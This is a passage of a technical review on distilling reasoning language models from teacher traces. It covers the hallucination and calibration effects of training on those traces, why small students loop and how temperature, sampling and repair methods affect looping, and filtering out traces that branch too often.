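| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% | −2.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% | −2.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% | −0.4 |

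Average accuracy fell for all five models, but only the 8B model had a large drop. These tests count a refusal or an unfinished response as wrong, so lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more false statements. Li and Ng (*The Hallucination Dilemma*, 2025) found higher hallucination rates in R1-distilled models on three other tests. They compared them with instruction-tuned models, so the drop doesn't depend on Yao and colleagues' choice of base models.

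Four models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning scored 0.6 to 4.7 points higher than their counterparts on both tests. These comparisons don't establish that reinforcement learning repairs the damage from SFT, because only one of the four models, GLM-4-Z1-32B, was compared with its own base model. Qwen3-32B was compared with itself with thinking mode off, so that pair measures the effect of writing a trace rather than the effect of training.

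In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that these models differ in training data, reward and optimisation method all at once. None of the 58 sources they examined met their criteria for evidence that a specific change both improves reasoning and reduces factual reliability under matched conditions. They stress that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

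To test the effect of raw traces cleanly, researchers would train three copies of one student on the same questions for the same number of updates. One copy would learn from a teacher's unfiltered traces, another from the same traces with false claims removed, and a third from the teacher's plain answers. The researchers would give each copy the same reasoning and factual tests before and after training, use the same grader throughout, and count wrong answers separately from refusals. No known study has run this test on ordinary raw traces. DeepSeek applied an answer filter to the R1 students' training data, so those students' losses in the table occurred despite filtering.

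### Reasoning past the right answer

Yao and colleagues looked for behaviours that might explain the wrong answers and described two. In flaw repetition, a model goes over the same faulty idea in slightly different words until it runs out of space, even if it could have recalled the fact. In a mismatch between reasoning and answer, the trace settles on one answer and the model then gives another. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, an R1-distilled student settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace but answered "Fred Hager". (The benchmark accepts Keppard, although Jelly Roll Morton led the well-known band of that name.)

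Flaw repetition appeared in 9.7% of an R1-distilled 7B student's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, the rates were 5.6% and 5.8%. Mismatches were rare in both models, at 1.0% to 1.7%. Model size may partly explain the difference in repetition, since GLM-4-Z1-32B has over four times as many parameters as the student. At least 80% of the student's wrong answers showed neither behaviour, so most of its errors need another explanation.

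The trace may lead the model away from a correct answer it already had. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, call this thinking-induced hallucination. They gave Qwen3 models the TriviaQA questions twice, with thinking mode off and on. The last column of the table shows the share of answers correct without thinking that became wrong with it.

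| Qwen3 model | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Right without thinking, wrong with it | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 21.8% |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 14.7% |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 14.4% |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 11.4% |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 10.2% |

Thinking helped every model overall, but the smallest model gave wrong answers to more than a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking, and the largest to a tenth. Random variation between responses may explain some of the changes in both directions. Traces that ended in these new errors often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". In mathematics, a model can find an error by redoing the calculation, but it has nothing to check a partly remembered name against.

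In an extreme case, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make teachers "undistillable" (*Distillation Traps and Guards*). The teachers still solved problems, but in text to which small models assign low probability. Students distilled from them became much less accurate. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, fell from 74.4% to 26.3% on commonsense questions.

Some of these students reached the right answer partway through, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same text, it kept the right answer in 89% to 95% of cases. Evidently, the students could still find the right answer but had lost the ability to stop there.

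Zhan and colleagues observed this in students of deliberately altered teachers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary distillation. Their results for plain SFT with unaltered teachers were mixed. Gemma-3-4B improved on all five tests of mathematics and knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B improved on the three knowledge tests, rising from 29.7% to 44.6% on one, but fell from 52.6% to 46.0% on the easier of the two mathematics tests.

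### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by grouping answers with similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Group m contains n_m of the n answers, with accuracy acc_m and average confidence conf_m. If a model's average confidence in a group is 90% and 70% of the answers are right, the gap is 0.2. Yao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence.

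By this measure, the error rose from 0.112 to 0.127 for the R1-distilled Qwen 14B and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, but fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Qwen3-14B is the most informative case because its TriviaQA accuracy rose slightly in the same comparison, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown an improvement. Its answers became more consistent than the gain in accuracy justified.

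Calibration does not always get worse. In the medical experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the calibration error on final answers fell from 0.096 to 0.034. That student trained and was tested on the same kind of multiple-choice question, whereas the R1 students trained mostly on mathematics and code, which are far from TriviaQA. But the medical student's good calibration on answers did not reveal that many more of its reasoning steps were wrong, and it hedged about as often as before. A hedged step was still about 24 percentage points more likely to contain an error than an unhedged one, so a reader could use hedging to compare steps within a trace but not to judge the trace as a whole.

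On-policy distillation can also pass on false confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes students that adopt a teacher's optimistic tone even on questions too hard for them. It proposes keeping the teacher's signal for the reasoning but replacing the student's stated confidence with a target based on the student's own performance.

Models can also learn caution from traces that contain examples of it. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) fine-tuned models on traces for document-based questions, including some that called for a refusal. The score for refusing at the right times, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83 in all eight pairs of models. However, training made the models find the true answer more often in only 7 of 12 configurations.

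### What filtering did to a student's doubts

*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) compares filtered and unfiltered traces with everything else fixed. The teacher was DeepSeek's R1-distilled Llama 8B, and the student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers showed the teacher the correct diagnosis while it wrote each trace, much as Aneesh and colleagues did with reaction products. The traces often revealed this with phrases such as "I think the ground truth is nemaline myopathy".

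One student trained on all 18,388 traces as written, and the other on the same traces after a program had deleted these phrases. The teacher did not see the diagnosis in the final test.

| | Unfiltered student | Filtered student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 17.2% | 19.6% | 15.5% |
| Self-corrections per response | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Expressions of uncertainty per response | 4.53 | 2.12 | 4.09 |
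| Confident assertions per response | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The student trained on unfiltered traces produced claims to know the "ground truth" in 33.9% of its responses, though it had not been given the diagnosis. Of those responses, 89% named the wrong disease. Such claims were always true in the training data, and the student reproduced their form with a guessed diagnosis.

Filtering gave the student about 47 more correct diagnoses out of 2,000. The student gained about 48 on cases where the unfiltered student had named a false "ground truth", lost about 20 where the unfiltered student had named the right one, and gained about 19 where the phrase never appeared. Singh and colleagues trained each student only once, so a gain of this size could partly reflect chance differences between runs.

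Filtering changed the student's tone much more than its accuracy. The filtered student expressed uncertainty less than half as often as the unfiltered one and corrected itself less than a fifth as often, but it was still wrong in four cases out of five. Singh and colleagues suggest that the phrases had prompted the unfiltered student to argue with its own supposed ground truth, which would explain why deleting them removed so much of the doubt. The filtered student's remaining self-corrections did not reliably indicate errors. It corrected itself 1.3 times as often in wrong responses as in right ones, a ratio too close to 1 to rule out chance, compared with 1.5 times for the unfiltered student.

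## Why a student loops when its teacher does not

A model loops when it repeats the same text or reasoning step without making progress. Many loops continue until the response reaches its token limit, so the model never gives an answer.

Teachers' traces contain some repetition, which students can copy and filters can remove. But some students loop far more often than their teachers, and copying can't explain the excess.

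### How often students loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted loops in nine open reasoning models. They sampled 20 responses to each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, at six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. A response counted as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. The table shows seven of the models.

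| Model | Source of its traces | Greedy responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | R1 | 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | R1 | 49% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | R1 | 37% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |

The test for looping is deliberately strict. Under a looser threshold of ten tokens repeated ten times, even QwQ-32B counts as looping in 49% of its responses, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers read were false positives, such as an algebraic expression that a solution uses many times.

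QwQ-32B loops in 4% of its greedy responses, and a student that learned its behaviour perfectly would loop equally often. Its student OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30%. That is three times as often as the 7B student, which learned from the same teacher, so loops in the training traces can't explain the difference between the students either. DeepSeek's three Qwen students also loop more the smaller they are, although they differ in starting model as well as size. Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause.

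Models also tend to loop more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 and compared the hardest 20 with the easiest 20. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

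Pipis and colleagues compared a student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, with its teacher, QwQ-32B, on one AIME problem. Twelve letters are sorted into two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The student counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeated that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order until it reached its length limit. Pipis and colleagues cut this response just before the final loop and had both models continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did.

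They also sampled 50 continuations of the same text from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for any of the key ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's, so the teacher was far more likely to take a step that made progress.

The teacher can lose its advantage when the text it has to continue is bad enough. On another problem, the researchers gave QwQ-32B a response in which the student had gone over the same mistake several times and then listed the same sums repeatedly. All five of QwQ-32B's greedy continuations also looped. Exposure bias may therefore make loops worse, since a student's own text can contain long confused passages that are rare in its training data.

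### Steps the student can't tell apart

Imperfect learning could cause many kinds of error, so it doesn't by itself explain why the student loops. Pipis and colleagues propose an explanation based on the difference between hard and easy steps.

Suppose that at some point in a trace, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p and goes back with probability p, perhaps to restate an earlier result. There are n equally common types of problem, each with a different correct next step, and the student can't tell the types apart. Going back looks the same in all of them.

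The student must then use the same probabilities for every type of problem. Let q₀ be its probability of going back and q₁ to qₙ its probabilities for the n forward steps. Its average loss is

$$L = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another no longer reduces the loss, which requires

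$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} \quad\text{for every } i$$

Each probability is therefore proportional to its weight in the loss. Since the weights p and (1 − p)/n already add up to 1 over all the steps, the solution is

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The student divides the forward probability among n candidates but leaves the probability of going back whole. Greedy decoding goes back whenever p is larger than (1 − p)/n. If the teacher goes back 30% of the time, this happens once n reaches 3:

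| Forward steps the student can't tell apart (n) | Probability of each | Probability of going back | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Forward |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Forward |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | Back |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Back |

After going back, the student soon reaches the same decision with roughly the same probabilities, so it goes back again. The teacher gives the correct step a probability of 0.70, so it would always move forward under greedy decoding.

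The traces in this example contain no mistakes. Going back 30% of the time may be a good habit for the teacher, and every trace can end in a correct answer. A filter that keeps only traces with correct answers would keep them all, and the student would still loop. The calculation may also explain why ordinary instruction-tuned models often loop less than reasoning models, since their training examples contain fewer steps back.

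Real students can usually distinguish some of the candidates, so the formula describes an extreme case. A small student with less capacity to distinguish problems should be closer to that extreme, which fits the higher looping rates of small models.

### A test on star graphs

Pipis and colleagues tested this explanation on small graph puzzles for which they knew the teacher's exact probabilities. In each puzzle, a start node leads to a central node, the root, from which five branches extend. Each branch ends four steps from the root, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

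A training example lists the graph's connections, names the start and the goal, and then gives a walk between them. At every node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 or jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. All walks eventually reach the goal.

The only hard choice is at the root, where the model has to work out which of five connections leads to the goal. On a branch, only one connection leads onwards, and jumping back only requires copying the name of the start node. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed in 2024 that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn the choice at the root. The hedging formula with n = 5 therefore predicts a probability of 0.14 for each branch and 0.30 for going back.

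A model with about 85 million parameters, trained from scratch on two million walks, behaved much as predicted. Under greedy decoding, it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.48% of puzzles, whereas choosing a branch at random would reach it in 20%. Random sampling raised its accuracy only to about 20%, because the training walks never entered a wrong branch, so the model had no practice at leaving one to try another.

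In a second version, the training walks sometimes took a wrong branch, reached its end and started again. Greedy accuracy stayed near zero, but at a temperature of 1 the model reached the goal in 72.25% of puzzles.

Loops almost disappeared when the researchers made the puzzle easier by using branches that ended two steps from the root. The same kind of model then learned the right choice and solved nearly every puzzle at every temperature.

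Another test used the easier puzzle to compare model sizes, with more node names to make the task somewhat harder for small models. The table shows how often each model returned from the root to the start under greedy decoding, and the average probability it assigned to doing so. The teacher's probability was 0.30.

| Model | Returns per puzzle | Probability of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers (85M parameters) | 0 | 0.29 |
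| 2 layers (14M) | 10.4 | 0.36 |
| 1 layer (7M) | 53.0 | 0.53 |

All three models trained on the same kind of data, so the loops came from the smaller models' limited capacity. The two small models also exceeded the formula's prediction that the probability of going back stays at 0.30. Pipis and colleagues suggest that models that are under-trained or too small for a task rely too heavily on common, easily learned steps.

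The researchers retrained these toy models after a reader noticed that training had not masked the filler tokens added to make examples equally long. The correction changed some details but not the main conclusions, and it did not affect the tests on released models.

### Mistakes that persist across attempts

A student can also loop by making the same wrong choice each time it starts a new attempt. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error in a sum, reached a contradiction, then started again and repeated the error several times. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, starting at the first contradiction. QwQ-32B corrected the error in all 50, while the student corrected it in 19.

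To reproduce this in the star graphs, the researchers changed the training walks so that no choice was hard. Each walk started at the root, took one of the five branches at random and followed it to the end. If it missed the goal, it returned to the root and tried again. A perfect student would give each branch a probability of 0.20 on every visit to the root.

The trained model's errors were small, around 0.05, but not independent. The same branch had the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits to the root. With greedy decoding, this slight preference made the model loop. In a typical puzzle, it entered its most-visited branch about 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of puzzles. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy rose to about 99%.

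The model's preference for certain branches must come at least partly from what it learned about each graph. Its earlier choices were in the text it was continuing, so it could have copied them. But copying doesn't explain why the second most likely branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, because greedy decoding never chose that branch.

A small change to the training walks removed these loops. After the first visit to the root, the new walks took 0.1 from the probability of each branch already tried and shared it among the untried branches. After one failed attempt, the tried branch had a probability of 0.10 and each of the others 0.225, so an error of 0.05 could no longer make the tried branch the most likely. Greedy accuracy rose to 100%, and the model never entered the same branch twice.

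This suggests that developers could favour traces in which the teacher tries something new after a failed attempt, whether or not they also filter out wrong answers. Nobody has yet shown that this works with real traces, where it is much harder to tell whether two attempts use the same approach.

Hard choices and persistent errors can also combine. In a version with ten branches, the teacher gave the correct branch a probability of 0.5 and each of four wrong ones 0.125. A student that can't tell the branches apart can still recognise the one it has just tried, because that branch appears in its own text. Its best estimate of the teacher's probability for that branch is 0.125, which leaves 0.875 for the other nine, or about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the branch that has just failed. The trained model reached the goal in 15% of puzzles under greedy decoding and 80% at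 a temperature of 1.

### How a loop feeds itself

Once a loop starts, each repetition tends to make the next one more likely. In two looping responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the most likely next token varied normally at first, then rose towards 1 after the final loop began.

Pipis and colleagues found that very few looping examples are enough to produce this effect. Using the star graphs with a hard choice at the root, they replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only moved between the start and the root. The model's probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without the looping walks, the probability stayed roughly constant or drifted down.

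The effect was large at low temperatures. In the version without wrong branches, at a temperature of 0.2, average returns to the start rose from 6.2 to 33.5, and accuracy fell from 19.8% to 10.0%.

Even a few looping examples matter because each repetition makes it much more likely that the text is a looping walk. A round trip from the start to the root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, in an ordinary training walk and 1 in a looping walk. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds of a looping walk by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Starting from 0.1%, the probability of a looping walk rises to 34% after four round trips, 71% after five and 92% after six. A student that has learned the training data well should then continue the loop.

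This is the strongest argument for using a repetition filter to remove even rare loops from the traces, since those loops cause the student's looping. The student can loop even if it learns the traces perfectly, and better training on the same data could make it loop more.

However, the evidence comes from a toy task with very regular loops, and the effect varied even in the star graphs. When the training walks chose branches at random, the probability of repeating a choice built up only when 1% of the walks looped, and this buildup barely changed the results at positive temperatures.

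Real models also continue repeated text when they haven't been trained on reasoning traces. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated ordinary sentences up to 200 times and measured the odds eleven models assigned to continuing the pattern at each token. By the end, the typical odds were at least 400 to 1 in every model. Only one of the eleven was an R1 student, and the others included standard instruction-tuned models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

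Much of a student's tendency to loop is probably in place before distillation. Pretraining data contains repeated text, and models have internal mechanisms for copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same words. Filtering the traces can keep distillation from strengthening this tendency but probably can't remove it.

### What temperature repairs

Developers usually deal with loops by raising the temperature. The hedging example shows why this works. With five forward steps at 0.14 each and a backward step at 0.30, temperature has the following effect:

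| Temperature | Chance of going back | Average steps back before moving forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 42% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | No limit |

At a temperature of 1, the student goes back only as often as the teacher, but it hasn't learned which forward step is right. In the star graphs whose training walks included wrong branches, the teacher chose the correct branch half the time, but a student that can't tell the branches apart chooses it only 14% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the trained model's outputs averaged 67.4 steps, 2.74 times the 24.6 steps of a perfect learner, and more than a quarter failed to reach the goal.

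When the learning errors were small, raising the temperature corrected almost all of their effects. When branches in the training walks were chosen at random, the model's outputs averaged 29.6 steps at a temperature of 1, compared with 29.9 for the teacher's.

Released models look more like the hard case. On AIME, higher temperatures removed most of the OpenThinker3 students' loops, but the students still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. A student can therefore loop rarely at the recommended temperature and still spend many tokens on unproductive reasoning.

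The sampling method can also cancel the benefit of a higher temperature. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9. If the token that continues a loop has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only one left and the loop can't end there. Chen and Wang found that in the R1-distilled Qwen 7B, 88% of the passages they tested ended up with no exit at any token.

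Keeping all the tokens guarantees that the model can leave a loop, but it may take too long to do so. If each token continues the loop with a probability of 0.9999, the loop has a 74% chance of lasting another 3,000 tokens. In a test on structured outputs such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the length limit in 59 of 360 responses with its usual settings. Keeping all the tokens at the same temperature of 0.6 reduced this only to 53. Keeping all the tokens and raising the temperature to 1 reduced it to 24.

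Another common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used, but it can also block repetition that the task requires. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a penalty that targets repeated sequences, lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points because derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. They replaced it with a penalty that grows each time the same continuation occurs. Accuracy stayed at its normal level, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped until it reached the length limit.

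### Loops of digits and loops of statements

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test called LoopBench to provoke two kinds of loop. A number loop repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens, and a statement loop repeats one or more sentences. The test's 700 tasks include long division, square roots to hundreds of digits, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. AIME problems produce one kind of loop more than the other.

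The table shows the share of responses with each kind of loop at three temperatures. All models ran with a mild repetition penalty, and the other sampling settings changed slightly with temperature.

| Model | Number loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Statement loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 31% / 17% / 15% | 61% / 45% / 4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 21% / 14% / 11% | 45% / 36% / 2% |
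| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16% / 9% / 3% | 7% / 6% / 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% / 24% / 18% | 8% / 6% / 2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20% / 28% / 39% | 33% / 13% / 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51% / 19% / 15% | 1% / 1% / 3% |

Number loops occur in every type of model, including those never trained on long traces. Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. A high temperature removes most statement loops but leaves many number loops, and in Phi-4-reasoning number loops become more common as the temperature rises.

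Some of the number loops may be correct answers. One sample task asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so a model that followed the instructions would write 700 zeros, enough to count as a loop if each zero is a separate token.

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict the AIME results. Part of the conflict comes from their counting the two kinds of loop together. At a temperature of 0.6, the four January 2025 R1 students they tested had statement loops in 25% to 45% of responses, compared with 4% to 13% for the other open reasoning models. The rate also fell with size among the three Qwen students, but only from 45% to 36%.

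The main counterexample is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled student that looped less than QwQ-32B. Distillation evidently doesn't have to produce a model that loops. A better starting model or better traces may reduce the learning errors behind loops, but the comparison can't separate these causes because the newer student differs from the older ones in both.

Before a statement loop starts repeating text word for word, the model goes over the same ideas in different words and begins many sentences with "But" or "Wait". The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to detect this stage. For the R1-distilled Qwen 7B, it flagged 74% of loops before they began, about 1,660 tokens early on average, but it also flagged 24% of normal responses. This early stage resembles the flaw repetition that Yao and colleagues described on factual questions.

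### Repairing a model that loops

Developers can also train a finished model to stop looping. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method that targets only the token where a loop begins. The company collects looping responses from the model, finds the first token of the first repeat, and trains the model to prefer plausible alternatives from its own predictions at that position.

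In the company's tests, this reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4% of responses in an early version of its own 2.6B model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. After the repair, both models scored best at low temperatures, so part of the apparent benefit of high temperatures for reasoning came from avoiding loops. Training for too long made the models worse and often created new loops. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, presents this kind of repair as a standard stage between SFT and reinforcement learning.

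A more radical idea is to edit a few of the model's internal units without any training. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma et al., 2026) tried this on Google's Gemma 4 models, which loop when asked for long factual lists. One model listed 47 constellations, mostly correctly, then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry up to 88.

In the smallest model, the researchers reversed the sign of one neuron's output. On the prompts they had used to choose the neuron, this removed all 13 loops in 128 responses. On new prompts and random seeds, it removed five loops but caused three new ones, so the total fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 responses. Fewer of these responses ended by themselves.

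Larger edits worked better. Across four Gemma models, the selected edits cut loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new responses. The number of units edited ranged from two neurons in the smallest model to 1,062 in the largest. In some settings, random edits of the same size did about as well. These results don't support the idea of a single "loop neuron". They also come from factual lists, so they may not apply to distilled students doing mathematics.

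The researchers also compared a 100-neuron edit with Liquid AI's method on Qwen3.5-4B, where 181 of 400 responses looped before any repair. Liquid AI's method removed the repetition from all 181, but 113 of them still ran to the token limit. The neuron edit removed it from 111, and 54 of those still ran to the limit.

In the two larger Gemma models, too, the edits often replaced exact repetition with endless self-correction over a fact the model couldn't recall. The hedging explanation would predict this, because a repair can make the backward step less likely, but the student still has to learn the forward step.

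## Repetitive habits copied from the traces

A student that imitates its teacher well will also copy the teacher's repetitive habits. Teachers start one idea after another without working any of them out, recheck answers they have already confirmed, and sometimes repeat the same text until they reach the output limit. A student can also loop when none of its training traces contains a loop.

A developer can filter out repetitive traces, but a filter that checks only the final answer keeps most of them, because a repetitive trace can still end in the right answer.

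### Two teachers, one set of problems

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared two teachers of similar ability, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1) and gpt-oss-120b. They gave both teachers the same set of roughly 500,000 hard mathematics problems and kept only traces that reached the right answer in under 32,000 tokens. They then trained four base models on each teacher's traces, with the same settings and about the same number of updates.

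The table shows averages over five mathematics tests, including AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Student | Trained on R1 traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% | +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% | +5.3 |

Both training sets used the same problems and contained no wrong answers, so neither the choice of problems nor wrong answers can explain the gap. The gap appeared mostly on hard tests. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, the choice of teacher changed each Qwen student's score by less than a point.

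The training loss was misleading. It settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and at about 0.6 on gpt-oss's, which would normally suggest that R1's traces suited the students better. The tokens with the highest loss were mostly those that start a new step, such as "Perhaps" in R1's traces and "Thus" in gpt-oss's. After training, a selection of these tokens averaged a loss of 1.53 for R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss, so they were about equally hard to predict in both sets of traces.

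R1's traces had a lower overall loss because they had more easy tokens between the hard ones. If the easy tokens had an average loss of 0.05, hard tokens would make up about 13% of R1's text, for an overall loss of 0.25, and 32% of gpt-oss's, for an overall loss of 0.6.

R1's traces are also longer, so its students might have scored lower because their responses hit the token limit. Li, Xi and colleagues tested this by raising the limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens. The Qwen2.5-7B student of R1 improved from 49.5% to 54.9%, about what the gpt-oss student had scored under the lower limit. The gpt-oss students still led when both groups had the higher limit. Training for up to 4,500 updates did not close the gap either.

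### Ideas without follow-through

To find out how the traces differed, Li, Xi and colleagues split 100 traces from each teacher into steps of about a sentence each. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, label each step as proposing a new idea, deducing something from the previous step, verifying a result or backtracking. The labels matched human judgement on 92.5% of 200 sampled steps.

| | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | gpt-oss-120b |
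|---|---|---|
| Average steps per trace | 260 | 113 |
| Steps that propose an idea | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Steps that deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Proposals followed directly by another proposal | 53% | 34% |

These figures imply that a typical R1 trace contains about 87 proposals, compared with 25 in a gpt-oss trace for the same problem. R1 also makes more deductions in total, but it drops over half of its ideas, at least temporarily, after one sentence.

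The students copied this pattern. On AIME 2024, the Qwen3-8B student of R1 was 12% more likely than the gpt-oss student to follow one proposal with another. In one attempt, the R1 student had to find where a parabola crosses a rotated copy of itself. It suggested that the point might stay fixed under the rotation, that it might lie at 60 degrees from the axis, and that it might lie on the axis. It then tried to guess from the form of the expected answer. It did not write an equation for the rotated curve anywhere in the passage.

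Imperfect learning may make the habit worse, since "Perhaps", like a step back, fits almost anywhere in a trace.

If many of R1's steps don't help reach the answer, deleting some of them should barely reduce the students' accuracy. Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained the students. Students of gpt-oss lost more accuracy than students of R1, some of which improved on individual tests. The same contrast held for Qwen3-8B when the researchers deleted 20% or 30% of the steps. The improvements were small. With 20% of steps deleted, the R1 student's score on BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems, rose by about one point.

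In the Sky-T1 experiments, deleting more steps steadily lowered performance, but the smallest deletion tested was a third of the steps, and the teacher was an early version of QwQ-32B. Random deletion also removes useful steps along with unnecessary ones.

### Removing the traces that branch most

A better approach is to remove whole traces that branch too often. Labelling every step in 500,000 traces would cost too much, so Li, Xi and colleagues used two rough measures. One compares the number of steps the two teachers took on the same problem:

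$$r = \frac{n_{\text{R1}} - n_{\text{gpt-oss}}}{n_{\text{R1}}}$$

For traces of average length, with 260 and 113 steps, r is 0.57. A high r suggests that R1 took many steps that the problem didn't need. The other measure, which needs only R1's traces, is the share of steps that contain a branching word, such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively".

The researchers removed the traces with the highest values and retrained the students for the same number of updates. The table shows average scores for the branching-word measure and two controls, one that removed the half of the traces that branched least and one that removed the longest fifth.

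| Student and response limit | All R1 traces | Without the most branching 10% | 20% | 50% | Without the least branching 50% | Without the longest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 57.4% | 58.2% | 59.4% | 59.6% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | 49.5% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens | 54.9% | 58.5% | 58.0% | 55.8% | 50.5% | 48.4% |

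The largest average gain, 3.6 points, came from removing 10% of the traces and testing with the higher limit. Under the ordinary limit, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 points. The step-count measure gave similar but mostly smaller gains.

Gains of one or two points could come from chance differences between training runs, since the reported error margins measure only the variation from repeatedly sampling the same trained student. The comparison between subsets of equal size is stronger evidence. Li, Xi and colleagues ran this comparison at three sizes for both students, and the traces that branched less always produced the better student.

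Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered every average by 2.9 to 6.5 points, so the filter does more than remove long traces. A long derivation can be worth copying if its steps build on each other.

Branching explains only part of the difference between the teachers. The best filtered set raised Qwen3-8B from 57.4% to 59.6%, but training on gpt-oss traces raised it to 62.7%. The rest of the gap may come from branching that the word count missed or from other differences in how the teachers write. All of these results are in mathematics, and exploring several ideas may be more useful in other subjects.

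Every R1 trace in the experiment had already passed a filter for correct answers. That filter evidently doesn't ensure a good trace, because it doesn't measure how much of the reasoning was worth copying.

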